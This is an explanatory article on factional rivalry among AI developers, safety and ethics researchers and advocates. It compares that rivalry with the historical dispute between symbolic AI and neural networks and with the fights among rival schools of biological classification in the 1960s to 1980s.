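# Factional conflicts among AI developers, safety researchers and advocates

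## The groups involved and what they compete for

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) build AI systems, some study the harm those systems do or might do, and some campaign to speed development up or to stop it. Many of them belong to factions, which are groups within a larger field whose members support one another and compete with rival groups for resources, standing or control. The AI factions disagree about how dangerous the technology is, which harms matter most and who should decide. They also compete for the same donors, graduates, journalists and legislators, so it can be hard to separate their arguments about AI from their rivalry. Sociologists and historians had the same difficulty with older scientific disputes, and some of their concepts are useful here.

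### The main groups

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including loss of human control. Much of their technical work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Some work inside the labs. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, that Anthropic began in 2021 when seven senior people left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough. Others work outside the labs, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

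AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru examined bias in AI at Google until 2020. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League.

Pause campaigners want laws or treaties to stop or suspend development of the most capable AI. A prominent campaigner is Nate Soares of MIRI, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a news story from the radio station WBHM, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Soares warns that time is running out.

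The largest funder of safety work is probably Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Justen puts its spending on the risks of advanced AI at more than $530 million since 2016.

Investors and officials who favour fast development include Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. People in this group argue that delay also does harm, because AI might have saved lives and led to discoveries in the meantime. They also fear that governments will use AI rules to extend their power, and that large companies will use talk of safety to shut out small ones.

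### Two maps, 2023 and 2026

Observers have tried to sort the people involved into factions. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders described three in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023). Their "doomsayers" fear that AI could wipe out humanity, their "reformers" worry about racist policing tools, sexist hiring software and badly paid data workers, and their "warriors" speak of national security and competition with China. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), written for readers who follow American politics, describes six. Gage did not set out to update the earlier list, so the two match only roughly.

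| 2023 map | 2026 map | What marks the 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Doomsayers | AI Safety | Wants binding rules for frontier labs, with support from both US parties |
| Reformers | AI Ethics | Has influence but spends nothing on elections |
| Reformers, in part | AI Populists | Object to who controls AI more than to the technology |
| Warriors | Tech Right | Wants one federal law to override state AI laws |
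| No equivalent | MAGA Populists | Belong to Trump's base but distrust large technology companies |
| No equivalent | Pragmatists | Work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns |

Part of the difference reflects events, as resentment of AI companies has become a political force, aimed mainly at data centres. Qureshi, a podcast host who interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun about this in June 2026, describes AI populists as people who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense. Part of the difference also comes from method, because Schneier and Sanders sorted people largely by the words they used in public, while Gage looked at beliefs, funders and positions on legislation. By March 2026, Schneier and Sanders were instead describing the American debate as populism against institutionalism, in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms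 Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. Party labels have not been a much more reliable guide to people's positions. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) gives the example of New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, joined the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez to impose the first statewide moratorium on data centres, though the two still differ on AI.

Neither classification has a separate category for the frontier labs. Schneier and Sanders list Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the warriors and Bengio among the doomsayers. Yet in the same year both men endorsed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gage assigns the political money of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to the Tech Right and Anthropic's to AI Safety. Pause campaigners have no separate category either. The September 2026 edition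 of Gage's guide, *AI Factions*, treats the conflict between people who want to shut down AI development and people who support Anthropic as a dispute within one faction, although many of those involved consider it the most important conflict.

The people who classify these groups also have positions among them. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers, and Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer.

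### People and money that cross the lines

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of what became Open Philanthropy, published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute. Over the next few years he came to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI an official area for grants. He married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and joined the company in January 2025. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were major early investors in Anthropic, and Justen values their stake at more than $500 million. They reportedly moved it into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025.

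Yudkowsky now wants AI development shut down, but around 1998 he wanted to reach the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence transforms the world, as fast as possible. He called reaching it "the Interim Meaning of Life". In 2010 he introduced two founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks.

People at a single company can also pay for opposing sides. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants one federal law in place of state AI rules. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate that spending with them.) The largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants to make AI money "politically toxic", was another OpenAI employee, who had given $200,000 by the time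 of Gage's September edition. A camp is at best a description of what some people are doing together at the moment, and a person's employer or old friendships are weak evidence of what they believe.

### Five things they compete for

The groups compete first for money and computing power, because so much else depends on them. Academics once drove progress in AI, but training a leading model now takes so much computing power that only companies can afford it, and the centre of the field has moved to them.

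Staff have moved from universities to companies, which pay far more. Justen reports that 71% of people who finish a doctorate in AI go into industry and 20% into academia. In 2011 the split was roughly equal. Labs also compete for staff with each other and with the nonprofits that criticise them.

Public standing is the attention and trust a group has outside its own circle, and a group can buy at least the attention. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to make with it drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an episode of the programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. These figures don't show how many viewers were persuaded.

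The groups compete most visibly for control of organisations and laws. In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to penalise states that regulate AI. Steve Bannon, the populist supporter of Trump, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both opposed the measure, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Five months later Trump pursued the same aim through an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

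The groups also compete to define the problem, which is a less tangible prize. The terminology section of Gage's guide lists four meanings of the word "safety". To AI safety researchers it means preventing extinction, to AI ethics researchers preventing bias and discrimination, and to MAGA populists protecting children. The Tech Right considers it a disguise for regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules for its own benefit. All four groups could vote for a "safety institute" and then fight over whom it should hire. The group whose meaning a government or donor adopts has a good claim on the grants and posts that follow, so a dispute about the word can decide the other four contests.

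### Concepts from the sociology of science

In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1975) described science as a field, a system of positions whose holders compete for scientific authority. He defined that authority as both technical ability and social power, and concluded that nobody can separate the purely scientific causes of what scientists do from the purely social ones. Scientific capital is his term for the recognition and institutional power that scientists accumulate and compete for. *Social uses of science* (Bourdieu, 2019) contrasts two forms of it. One rests almost entirely on the esteem of peers, and the other on social power, such as a say over posts and budgets. A celebrated researcher may have plenty of the first and little of the second, while a grant officer may have the reverse. Having one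 form can help someone gain the other. When Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, publicly backed AI safety in 2023, they gave it a scientific credibility that its donors could not have supplied.

Bourdieu thought rivalry could help science because scientists produce work mostly for their competitors, who are the people best able and most eager to find the mistakes. This works only while the field stays fairly independent of outside powers, a condition AI meets poorly. Customers, investors, donors, legislators and YouTube viewers all judge the rival groups, and a group can win them over without convincing a single expert on the other side.

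Boundary work is the effort to argue that some people or activities fall outside legitimate science or expertise. The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the idea in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), after philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from everything else. He found that drawing the line helps scientists gain authority and careers, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and avoid political interference. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall competed with the clergy, who claimed authority over nature and had a hold on education, and with engineers, who could point to steam engines and telegraphs that owed little to university science. He presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, and as theoretical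 and pure when arguing against the engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and he could choose the one that suited the opponent. Something similar happens when critics of AI safety call its fears science fiction, or when people in industry dismiss sceptical academics as out of touch.

Interpretative flexibility means that the same evidence can support more than one defensible reading. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, some people compared it with what they had expected and took it as proof that progress had disappointed, while others compared it with earlier models and placed it on an exponential trend.

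A dispute reaches closure when people stop arguing about it, whether or not the evidence settled it. Better data can bring closure, but so can a loss of funding, and a closed question can reopen, as happened with the perceptron, an early neural network. Segmentation ends a conflict by separating the sides into different organisations, journals or disciplines. AI ethics and AI safety have partly separated in this way. Ethics researchers have their own conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and many people in AI safety discuss their work on the online forum LessWrong, but both groups still appear before the same regulators.

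### Facts, values and position

Evidence could in principle settle a disagreement about facts. People who disagree about values may accept the same facts and still want different things. People can also compete for position, such as a job, a grant or a chance to be heard, even when they agree about both facts and values.

The dispute over Anthropic involves facts, values and competition for influence, so settling the facts alone would not end it. Anthropic's defenders say that only a company at the frontier can do the research that advanced AI requires, push competitors to adopt better practices and warn credibly about the dangers. The factual question, which is hard to test, is whether a careful lab really has those effects or mostly adds another competitor to the race. People also disagree about whether it is right to help build something that one thinks could kill a great many people,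 and some of Anthropic's own safety staff have written openly about their doubts. The two sides compete as well to speak for AI safety, and for the recruits and donations that come with that role.

People competing for position can profit from a true belief, and may have taken their jobs because of it. Anthropic's employees earn their living from the idea that a careful lab belongs at the frontier, and a critic may wrongly conclude from this that the idea is false. By the same reasoning the critics would be wrong too, because they gain readers and donors from the opposite view. Gaining from a belief also doesn't establish a person's motive for holding it. In their 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders write that some of the warriors have "a simple motivation: money", but their main evidence is that the warriors' arguments suit technology companies. Gieryn, following the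 anthropologist Clifford Geertz, allows that the same set of ideas can both smooth over the contradictions in a person's situation and advance that person's interests, even when the person is sincere.

Dates can sometimes rule out a motive. Open Philanthropy took up AI risk in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so no stake in Anthropic can explain that decision, though the decision could still have been wrong. When a speaker has something to gain, it is reasonable to rely less on the speaker's word and more on evidence that a rival could check.

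## Symbolic AI against neural networks, 1957 to the 1990s

From the late 1950s, two groups of AI researchers disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine. Researchers in symbolic AI wrote programs that stored knowledge as symbols and manipulated them by explicit rules. Neural network researchers connected many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and trained the connections with examples. Most of the field had given up on neural networks by 1970. The argument restarted in the 1980s, and today nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks.

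In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran reconstructed the dispute from published papers and interviews with people on both sides. He argues that neural networks lost because their opponents had more money, computers and supporters, and that this defeat led to the technical judgment against them. Some of the people he interviewed gave a simpler explanation, that the methods and machines of the 1960s weren't good enough.

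### How a perceptron learns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s. The first large one, the Mark 1, filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight response units. Fixed, mostly random wiring joined the sensors to the association units. Only the connections from the association units to the response units could change, and electric motors turned the dials that stored their strengths.

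A response unit does one piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming signal v (0 or 1) by the strength of its connection, the weight w, and adds up the results. It then compares the total with a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

To train the unit, someone shows it a pattern and compares its output o with the desired output t. Each weight changes by η(t − o)v, where v is the input to that weight and η is a step size between 0 and 1. If the output is right, nothing changes. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the weights on the active inputs go up, and in the opposite case they go down. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights gives all the right answers, this rule will find such a set in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a leader of symbolic AI who became Rosenblatt's main critic, later said that he had not believed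 this at first and greatly admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

For some tasks, though, no suitable weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or" (XOR), which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. If the two inputs connect directly to a response unit, the four possible cases put these demands on the weights:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Correct output | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
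| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

The second and third rows together make w₁ + w₂ at least 2θ. The first row makes θ positive, so 2θ is larger than θ and the fourth row can't hold, which means training can't find weights that satisfy all four rows.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, lets the network compute XOR. Suppose the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. The two inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. A single active input then gives a total of 1, which switches the output on. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. Anyone could therefore set up such a network by hand, but researchers lacked a dependable rule by which a network could learn its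 hidden connections from examples. J. K. Hawkins explained both points in a 1961 review, using XOR as the example, eight years before the book that people usually credit with the discovery.

### The quarrel in public

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". For the demonstration, Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer because nobody had built the Mark 1 yet. The simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field and was correct in 97 trials out of 100. It could not have recognised a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape, because it judged similarity by how much two images overlapped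 on its sensors. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation in print the same year.

Symbolic AI researchers were scornful. One, whom the historian Pamela McCorduck did not name, called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream". Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant for the Navy, told Olazaran that a government office has to publicise its work to keep public support. Rosenblatt himself complained that the newspapers had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Symbolic AI later had similar trouble with the press. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which he denied saying. Charles Rosen, whose robot featured in the article, thought the article was full of rubbish but was pleased with the attention.

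Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in the Bronx, and around 1960 they argued so fiercely at conferences that people remembered the arguments as entertainment. Rosen, who was then working on a neural network at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), suspected that Minsky resented Rosenblatt as an upstart who was becoming famous in a field Minsky had tried and abandoned. Rosen was an opponent of Minsky's, and the only evidence he offered for this motive was the sequence of events.

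Minsky started out in neural networks. He built a learning machine based on them in 1951 and wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, uses these facts to question the familiar story of hostility between symbolic AI and connectionism, another name for the neural network approach. He says Minsky moved towards symbolic problem solving around 1955, at a friend's suggestion, and was still publishing theory about networks in 1972. He argues that most of the antagonism dates from the 1980s, when enthusiastic converts to neural networks exaggerated the differences. Berkeley is probably right that the groups overlapped more than later histories suggest. But his evidence for early goodwill comes partly from what Minsky told him in 1994, whereas Rosenblatt had already written in 1962 about the extent of the controversy since 1957.

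### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

In the early 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just come to MIT, began a detailed study of what perceptrons could not do. They published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969. Its main theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit receives signals from only a small part of the image. Minsky and Papert needed a restriction of this kind because a unit connected to the whole image could do the whole computation by itself.

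Parity, or whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even, is XOR extended to many inputs. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only if at least one association unit receives signals from every point in the image. They also proved that for a perceptron to compute whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, the number of points that a single association unit must cover grows without limit as the image grows.

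They gave a second proof about connectedness, similar to the XOR argument, for units that each cover only a small circle. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. To recognize the connected figures, the machine's total must pass the threshold after either change alone. Because no unit covers both ends, the effects of the two changes add together, so making both raises the total further and the machine wrongly reports a connected figure.

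Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program can solve either problem with a simple step-by-step procedure and very little memory. This point helped them against their rivals because symbolic AI researchers worked with ordinary programs.

Minsky and Papert proved almost nothing in *Perceptrons* about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

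Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, tells the story of this conflict as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences live happily together until "Lord DARPA" arrives with the largest coffers in the kingdom. (ARPA, later renamed DARPA, was the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.) The artificial sister wants the money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen she sends to kill the natural one. Papert admits to "some hostility" and says that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put networks to practical use. Minsky similarly told Olazaran that network researchers wanted money for bigger machines and "didn't seem to be going anywhere".

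But Papert insists that most of their motivation was intellectual. He says they wanted to know which tasks suit which kind of machine, and that more than half the book describes things perceptrons can do. He blames its reception on the culture of AI, in which people looked for one universal mechanism and so treated any limit as a condemnation. Papert was writing in 1988, when neural networks were fashionable again, so he had a reason to play down the attack. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert's confession about funding is easier to believe, because it did not help him in 1988.

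### Money, and why nobody could answer

Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, said its grants in the 1960s were about $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. It supplied about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated the money on a few centres, above all MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where symbolic AI was strong. The same centres had the best access to computers. Rosen's group at SRI did not get a computer for its experiments until 1964, four years into its main project.

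Rosenblatt never attracted ARPA money. Denicoff said this was because he wasn't offering a large practical pay-off, and was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to find more money well before the book came out. Politics may have hurt him too. Rosenblatt had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, although Yovits managed to fund him anyway. Later, the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military budget limited research spending to work with direct military relevance. Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, said after Rosenblatt's death that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which then "melted like summer snow". This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures for a single Navy grant, but O'Brien may have been counting other grants, since Rosenblatt also had projects on memory in rats and on finding distant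 planets.

By 1969 two of the three main neural network groups had left the field. Bernard Widrow at Stanford University had developed a learning rule with his student Marcian Hoff. He wanted to extend it to several adjustable layers, but told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he turned to antennas that used the same rule to tune out jamming, and engineers elsewhere used the rule in telephone equipment. When he saw *Perceptrons*, he thought its proofs were irrelevant because his own machines had been much more complicated than the ones in the book, but he had no reason to return to the field to say so.

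The SRI group was best able to contradict Minsky and Papert, but in effect it joined them. It had built Minos, a machine with 6,600 adjustable weights, and couldn't train a second layer either. When the group's Army money ran out, it hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosen then spent more than a year persuading ARPA to pay for a robot called Shakey.

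That left Rosenblatt, who was working at Cornell on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a sailing accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. His colleague David Block, a mathematician, wrote the main reply to Minsky and Papert's book in a review published in 1970. Block argued that people can't judge parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can tell just by looking whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so failing at such tasks was no great defect in a model of human perception. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure. Perceptron researchers had studied the simple machine first because it was simple, and what networks with more layers and with feedback could do was still mostly unexplored.

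These were fair points, and on the multilayer question Block's optimism had as little support as Minsky and Papert's pessimism. But he had no training rule to offer and was asking readers to wait for one. Symbolic AI researchers already had programs to show. Berkeley gives the example of Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra problems in a restricted form of English. Minsky said that it understood English, a claim that now looks badly exaggerated. Even so, network researchers had nothing as impressive, and a graduate student or funder choosing between the two approaches in 1970 had an easy decision.

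### How the dispute reopened

A few people kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, more of them in Europe than in the United States, and mostly as part of psychology or brain science. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out how to calculate the effect of every connection in a complicated system on its final error, and realised that this could train a multilayer network. By his account, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and Minsky told him it was not promising. His thesis committee also had doubts, and he eventually applied the method to political forecasting. Minsky, who remembered Werbos, told Olazaran that the idea was trivial, that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it, and that procedures of this kind usually got stuck.

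Several researchers rediscovered the method in the 1980s. The version that became widely used, published in 1986 by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, is called back-propagation. Rosenblatt's units jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a slight adjustment to a weight usually had no effect, and there was no way to tell which direction to adjust it. To make the method work, Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. A slight adjustment then changes the output slightly, and calculus can be used to find which direction reduces the error.

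Training first runs signals forward through the network to produce an output, then runs the error backward. For an output unit, the error signal is δ = (t − o) × s, where s is the slope of the curve at that point. A hidden unit has no target, so the procedure multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connecting link, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's slope. Each weight then changes by η × δ × the signal it carries, much as in Rosenblatt's rule. Back-propagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because the network can settle on wrong weights that no small change improves. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in practice.

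In an early demonstration of neural networks, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk to pronounce written English. It reached 95% accuracy on its training text and 78% on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, did better, but it had taken years to develop, whereas NETtalk took a summer.

Neural networks also had new supporters by this time. Some psychologists, including Rumelhart, had switched from symbolic AI because its programs handled errors, missing information and common sense badly. Physicists arrived after one of them, John Hopfield of Caltech, published a network in 1982 based on an analogy with magnetic materials. Computers were far cheaper, and engineers had begun to design machines with many processors working at once, which made a network of simple units seem less eccentric. According to a survey that Olazaran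 cites, the number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. DARPA commissioned a study, directed by Widrow, that proposed spending $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million.

Minsky and Papert republished their book in 1988 with new criticism of neural networks. Rumelhart's group had trained a small network to compute parity for four inputs, which took 45,200 presentations of the examples. The group counted this as a success, but Minsky and Papert questioned whether it was a good result and expected the method to deteriorate on large problems. Papert wrote that the new theories might rest on quicksand, since all the examples were toys. The dispute again showed interpretative flexibility and involved some of the same people and tasks as before, but this time the criticism did not stop researchers from working on neural networks.

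In 1991 Olazaran expected symbolic AI and neural networks to coexist, and through the 1990s they did, with neural networks as one accepted method among several. Neural networks became dominant after 2012, when a network trained by back-propagation on two graphics processors won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers then trained far larger networks on far more data. The language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell today are neural networks of this kind.

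### Power, or methods that didn't work?

In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the dispute resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own system for allocating money and authority. Part of this is hard to deny, since researchers treated a proof about one adjustable layer and a guess about several as a case against the whole approach, which they were not enough to establish. DARPA's 1988 study still repeated the story that the agency had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the XOR problem.

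The institutional explanation fits the timing less well. Widrow and the SRI group stopped working on neural networks around 1965 or 1966, about three years before *Perceptrons* was published. Minsky's arguments were already well known by then, and Rosen complained that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", so the critics surely had some influence. But both groups had also tried and failed to train more than one layer, and Widrow gave that failure as a reason for leaving when he was already a successful engineer with little need of an excuse.

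Yovits also thought that the 1960s were too early. He said that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period" and that a large machine would have been pointless because the means to build a useful one did not exist. Yovits had supported Rosenblatt and still resented the criticism from MIT, so he had no obvious wish to excuse the winners. But as a former funder, he may have liked to believe that more money would have made no difference.

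His point about hardware is only partly convincing. Papert argues that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could have been done in 1970 "with ease", so fashion revived neural networks, not technical progress. Minsky's remark about slow and expensive computers supports the hardware explanation. Papert must be right about the smallest examples, since a network that learned XOR needed only 2,232 presentations. NETtalk is a less clear case. It had about 18,000 weights, less than three times as many as Minos, but took about twelve hours to train on a 1980s computer.

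The lack of a training method was a greater obstacle than the hardware, and institutions again played a part. Werbos had such a method in the early 1970s but couldn't interest AI researchers in it. Minsky's technical objections were reasonable, but Werbos had no strong rival group to turn to for a second opinion. By 1988 such groups existed. Symbolic AI researchers were better funded than ever, but they couldn't end the debate again because their opponents had working demonstrations as well as allies.

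Olazaran would not accept this way of dividing the causes. He follows the sociologists Harry Collins and Bruno Latour in holding that technical superiority cannot explain how a dispute ends, because the participants settle what counts as superior during the dispute. This principle is a useful warning against judging the losers by what people learned afterwards, but as a rule it goes too far. No number of failed experiments could then count against the institutional explanation, and his own chapter on the mid-1960s describes many. The record fits a mixed account better. Technical failure drove most neural-network researchers out of the field, while the money and authority of symbolic AI helped turn a setback for one kind of network into a judgment against all of them, and helped that judgment last almost twenty years. Denicoff called the idea that money would have brought greater progress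 "too easy an answer", and nobody can say whether Rosenblatt would have found back-propagation with a grant the size of ARPA's.

The later success of neural networks doesn't settle the dispute for either side. Minsky and Papert were wrong to think that multilayer networks were sterile, and wrong again in 1988 about the effect of making them larger. But the networks that proved them wrong needed far more computing power than anyone could have bought in 1969, which is close to what Yovits had said.

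## Rival schools of biological classification

From the 1960s to the 1980s, three schools of biologists fought over how to classify living things. The American philosopher David Hull spent about fifteen years among them, studying the conflict as it happened, before he published *Science as a Process* in 1988. He came to think that factions, and even personal ambition, can help scientists find mistakes.

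### One crocodile, three classifications

Systematists are biologists who sort species into groups. In the 1960s the most established were evolutionary taxonomists, such as Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, who classified species by both their ancestry and how much they had changed. Pheneticists, led by Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath, grouped species by overall similarity. Cladists followed the German entomologist Willi Hennig and grouped species only by common descent.

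Five features of lizards, crocodiles and birds are enough to show the difference. The table also includes the salamander, a more distant relative, for comparison.

| Feature | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird | Salamander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | no | no | yes | no |
| Feathers | no | no | yes | no |
| Teeth | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Heart with four chambers | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gizzard (a stomach that grinds food) | no | yes | yes | no |

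A pheneticist groups animals by counting the features on which they match. The lizard and the crocodile match on three features out of five, the crocodile and the bird on two, and the lizard and the bird on none. The pheneticist therefore groups the lizard with the crocodile and places the bird separately. A real phenetic study would use far more features and do the arithmetic by computer.

A cladist asks which of the matches point to a recent common ancestor. *Phylogenetic Analogies in the Conceptual Development of Science* (Mishler, 1990) explains Hennig's central insight that inherited similarities are of two kinds. Two species may both have kept a feature from a distant ancestor, or a more recent ancestor may have acquired it and passed it only to its descendants. Only the second kind shows that the species are close relatives. The salamander also has teeth and lacks wings and feathers,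 so the lizard and the crocodile probably kept these traits from a distant ancestor. The four-chambered heart and the gizzard are new, so they link the crocodile to the bird.

Cladists prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes, a rule called parsimony. If crocodiles and birds are the closest relatives, each of the five features has to change only once. If crocodiles and lizards are the closest relatives, the heart and the gizzard each need two changes, for a total of seven. Pairing lizards with birds also takes seven. Sometimes a feature does evolve more than once, as the four-chambered heart did when it evolved separately in mammals. Systematists call this kind of misleading match homoplasy.

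An evolutionary taxonomist can accept the cladist's tree and still put birds in their own class because they have changed so much, while leaving crocodiles with lizards among the reptiles. Cladists don't allow this because they require a group to contain all the descendants of a common ancestor, and a reptile group without birds leaves some out.

Pheneticists argued that nobody can observe ancestry directly, so a classification should rest on traits that anyone can measure. Evolutionary taxonomists thought that ignoring the enormous difference between a bird and a crocodile threw away useful information. Cladists replied that descent is a fact, while how much difference warrants a separate class is a matter of taste. Much of the dispute was therefore about the purpose of classification, which more anatomical evidence could not settle.

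### Hull among the systematists

In April 1973 the editor of *Systematic Zoology*, where the schools did much of their fighting, asked Hull to referee a manuscript by Gareth Nelson. Nelson complained about how Mayr, Simpson and other authorities had treated Leon Croizat, an unorthodox biogeographer. Hull decided to investigate this kind of treatment himself. He wanted to know how much science depends on reason and evidence and how much on power and prestige, and he was sure that it depended on both.

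Hull started with the pheneticists at the University of Kansas. He went to meetings, joined in the work of professional societies and refereed papers. He then realised that Nelson had unintentionally started a new school, the cladists, and studied them too. Some of his subjects read the book before it came out. Sokal read the first half, while Nelson, Norman Platnick and James Farris commented mainly on the parts about cladists. People in every camp thought Hull had treated their enemies too gently, which he took as a possible sign of fairness.

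Hull also used the journal's editorial records, including referees' reports, which outsiders seldom see. Many systematists believed that *Systematic Zoology* had favoured certain approaches in certain periods. According to *Social Construction in Two Biologists' Articles*, a study of how two biologists got disputed papers into print, Hull found no evidence for this. Individual referees may still have favoured their own side, since his result concerns the journal's overall treatment of each approach and an editor can balance a friendly report with a hostile one. Authors who expect a bad reception may also send their papers elsewhere and never appear in the records. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about a faction's claims that a journal is biased against it.

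### How factions could be useful

*A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, Hull's summary of the book's theory, compares scientific change with evolution. Few scientists were willing to believe that species evolve until someone proposed a mechanism, and Hull thought philosophers should be just as reluctant to say that ideas evolve until they have one too. His own mechanism starts with scientists' curiosity about the world and their desire for credit, above all the credit they get when other scientists use their work.

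No scientist can do everything alone, so scientists build on each other's results. Citing those results credits the people who produced them and supports the new claim. But a scientist who builds on a false result may lose years of work, so scientists have a selfish reason to check what they rely on. They also have a selfish reason to publish carefully, since nobody will use the work of someone who is often wrong. Hull used this self-interest to explain why scientists punish inventing data more severely than stealing ideas. Stealing an idea harms the person who had it, whereas inventing data harms everyone who relies on it.

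Factions help in two ways. A new idea usually has faults at first, and allies give one another the time and encouragement to repair them before outsiders dismiss it. Allies are bad at finding the deeper faults, though, because they share assumptions and gain if the idea succeeds. Rivals look harder because they benefit from its failure, so the community can correct its errors even if most of its members are stubborn and partisan. Bourdieu had also noticed that a scientist's competitors are the best critics. Hull added that scientists need to use one another's results, which gives even bitter enemies a reason to be accurate.

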